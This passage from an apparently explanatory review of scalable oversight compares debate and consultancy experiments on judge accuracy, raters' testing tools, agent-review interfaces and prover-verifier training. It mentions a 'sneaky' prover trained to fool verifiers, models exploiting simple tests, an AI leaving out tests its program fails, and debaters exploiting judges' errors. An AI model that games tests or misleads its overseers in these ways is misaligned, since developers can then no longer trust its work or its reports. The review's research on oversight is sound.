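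Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The gain from debate looks larger than it is, because judges who dropped a mistaken belief and guessed between the two options would also improve, from 41% to 50% on average. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the 9-point gap between their final scores. However, people in another group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, so debate probably did help, but only modestly.

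The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after debate, so debate did more than make the judges consistent. Votes weighted by confidence were only 65.3% accurate, far below the 95% to 98% that Khan and colleagues got from pooled judges. Either the arguments contained too little evidence or the judges made the same mistakes. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

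The judges' confidence was also less useful than in Khan and colleagues' study with verified quotations. In that study, judges of non-interactive debates were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges were at least 85% confident in 28% of their verdicts, and 75% of those were right.

### Why the results differ

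The experiments gave judges different evidence and used different comparisons. In the last two rows of the table, the figures without arguments are based on the judges' verdicts before the debate.

| Study | Evidence besides the arguments | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Story for 90 seconds, quotations | 72–74% | – | 68–72% |
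| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Story for up to 5 minutes, quotations | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Verified quotations | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | None | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

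Debate seems to work best when it gives the judge verified evidence from a text she can't read. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the judges with 60% accuracy saw no quotations, so the rise to 88% with debate combines the effects of quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues gave quotations to judges with and without arguments, and found that the arguments didn't improve accuracy.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate both with the evidence hidden from the judges and with it visible. The judges were language models, so the results may not hold for people. When the judges couldn't see the source article, all but the weakest were more accurate with debate than without help. They were more accurate still when they could read the article. On questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judges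 had the same information as the debaters, debate brought little or no benefit over answering directly.

The lens model offers an explanation. Quotations from a hidden text raise task predictability, which helps any judge who can read them. If the judge already has all the evidence, debate can help only by improving her knowledge or attention. That requires persuading her to weigh the evidence differently, which a wrong argument can do as well as a right one.

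Kenton and colleagues also warn that consultancy is an easy standard to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time. They therefore looked at cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges followed a lone consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the consultant, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. This suggests that debate may be more useful for catching errors than for raising average accuracy, particularly when the model is usually right.

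### Tools in raters' hands

A rater can also collect evidence herself by searching the web, running the code or writing a test. Since she chooses what to look for, a persuasive model has less control over what she sees.

Raters who have a tool may not use it well. The crowd workers who missed factual errors in assertive answers could check facts online, and the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could run tests. Neither study had a group without the tool, so the results don't show how much the tools helped.

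The chance that testing reveals a fault depends on which inputs the rater tries and how many. If a program fails on 20% of all possible inputs, five random tests will reveal the fault 67% of the time, and twenty will reveal it 99% of the time. But if the rater tries only simple inputs, and the program fails on 5% of those, five tests will reveal the fault just 23% of the time. Models can exploit this weakness when developers reward them for passing simple tests.

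Tools can also make ratings less consistent. Two raters who write different tests for the same program collect different evidence, and one may see a failure that the other doesn't. The same rater may also write different tests on different days. A developer could improve both consistency and task predictability by running a large set of tests once and showing every rater the results. The AI that wrote the program shouldn't choose the tests, because it could leave out those that the program fails.

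When an AI agent does a long task, such as researching a question on a computer, the rater may have too much evidence to search through. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people checking an ordinary detailed record of an agent's actions missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. The speed is useful to a developer who pays reviewers by the hour, but the added confidence could lead reviewers to stop checking too early.

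### Solutions written to be checked

A developer can train the model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of giving raters better tools. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that fool it. Training alternates between the verifier and the provers, so the verifier gets harder to fool and the helpful prover has to write solutions that even a weak checker can follow.

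Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As the provers' training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

This is promising, but the same pattern could appear if people just became more lenient. Suppose that before training, a rater approves 70 of 100 correct solutions and 40 of 100 wrong ones. After training, the solutions are more polished and she approves 85 and 60. Her accuracy has risen from 70% to 85% on correct solutions and fallen from 60% to 40% on wrong ones, but her sensitivity (d′) is still 0.78. If the helpful prover's solutions are mostly correct, approving more of everything will look like better judgment. A developer would use only the helpful prover, so it matters most whether people get better at catching the mistakes it still makes.

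Giving the solutions to an expert with plenty of time would also show whether the training made existing steps easier to follow or added steps the model used to leave out.

Debate can also be used to train models for the same purpose. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges become more accurate as the debaters get stronger, even in a single round where the debaters never respond to each other. In that format, judges also reached more accurate verdicts with models trained to debate than with models trained as consultants, although they saw two separate arguments in both cases. Training against an opponent therefore seems to improve the arguments themselves, not just the replies.

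Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge's errors. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and others in which this happened when a weaker language model judged debates during training, although accuracy on mathematical problems also rose. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight methods in production, so the evidence on how they work comes from experiments.
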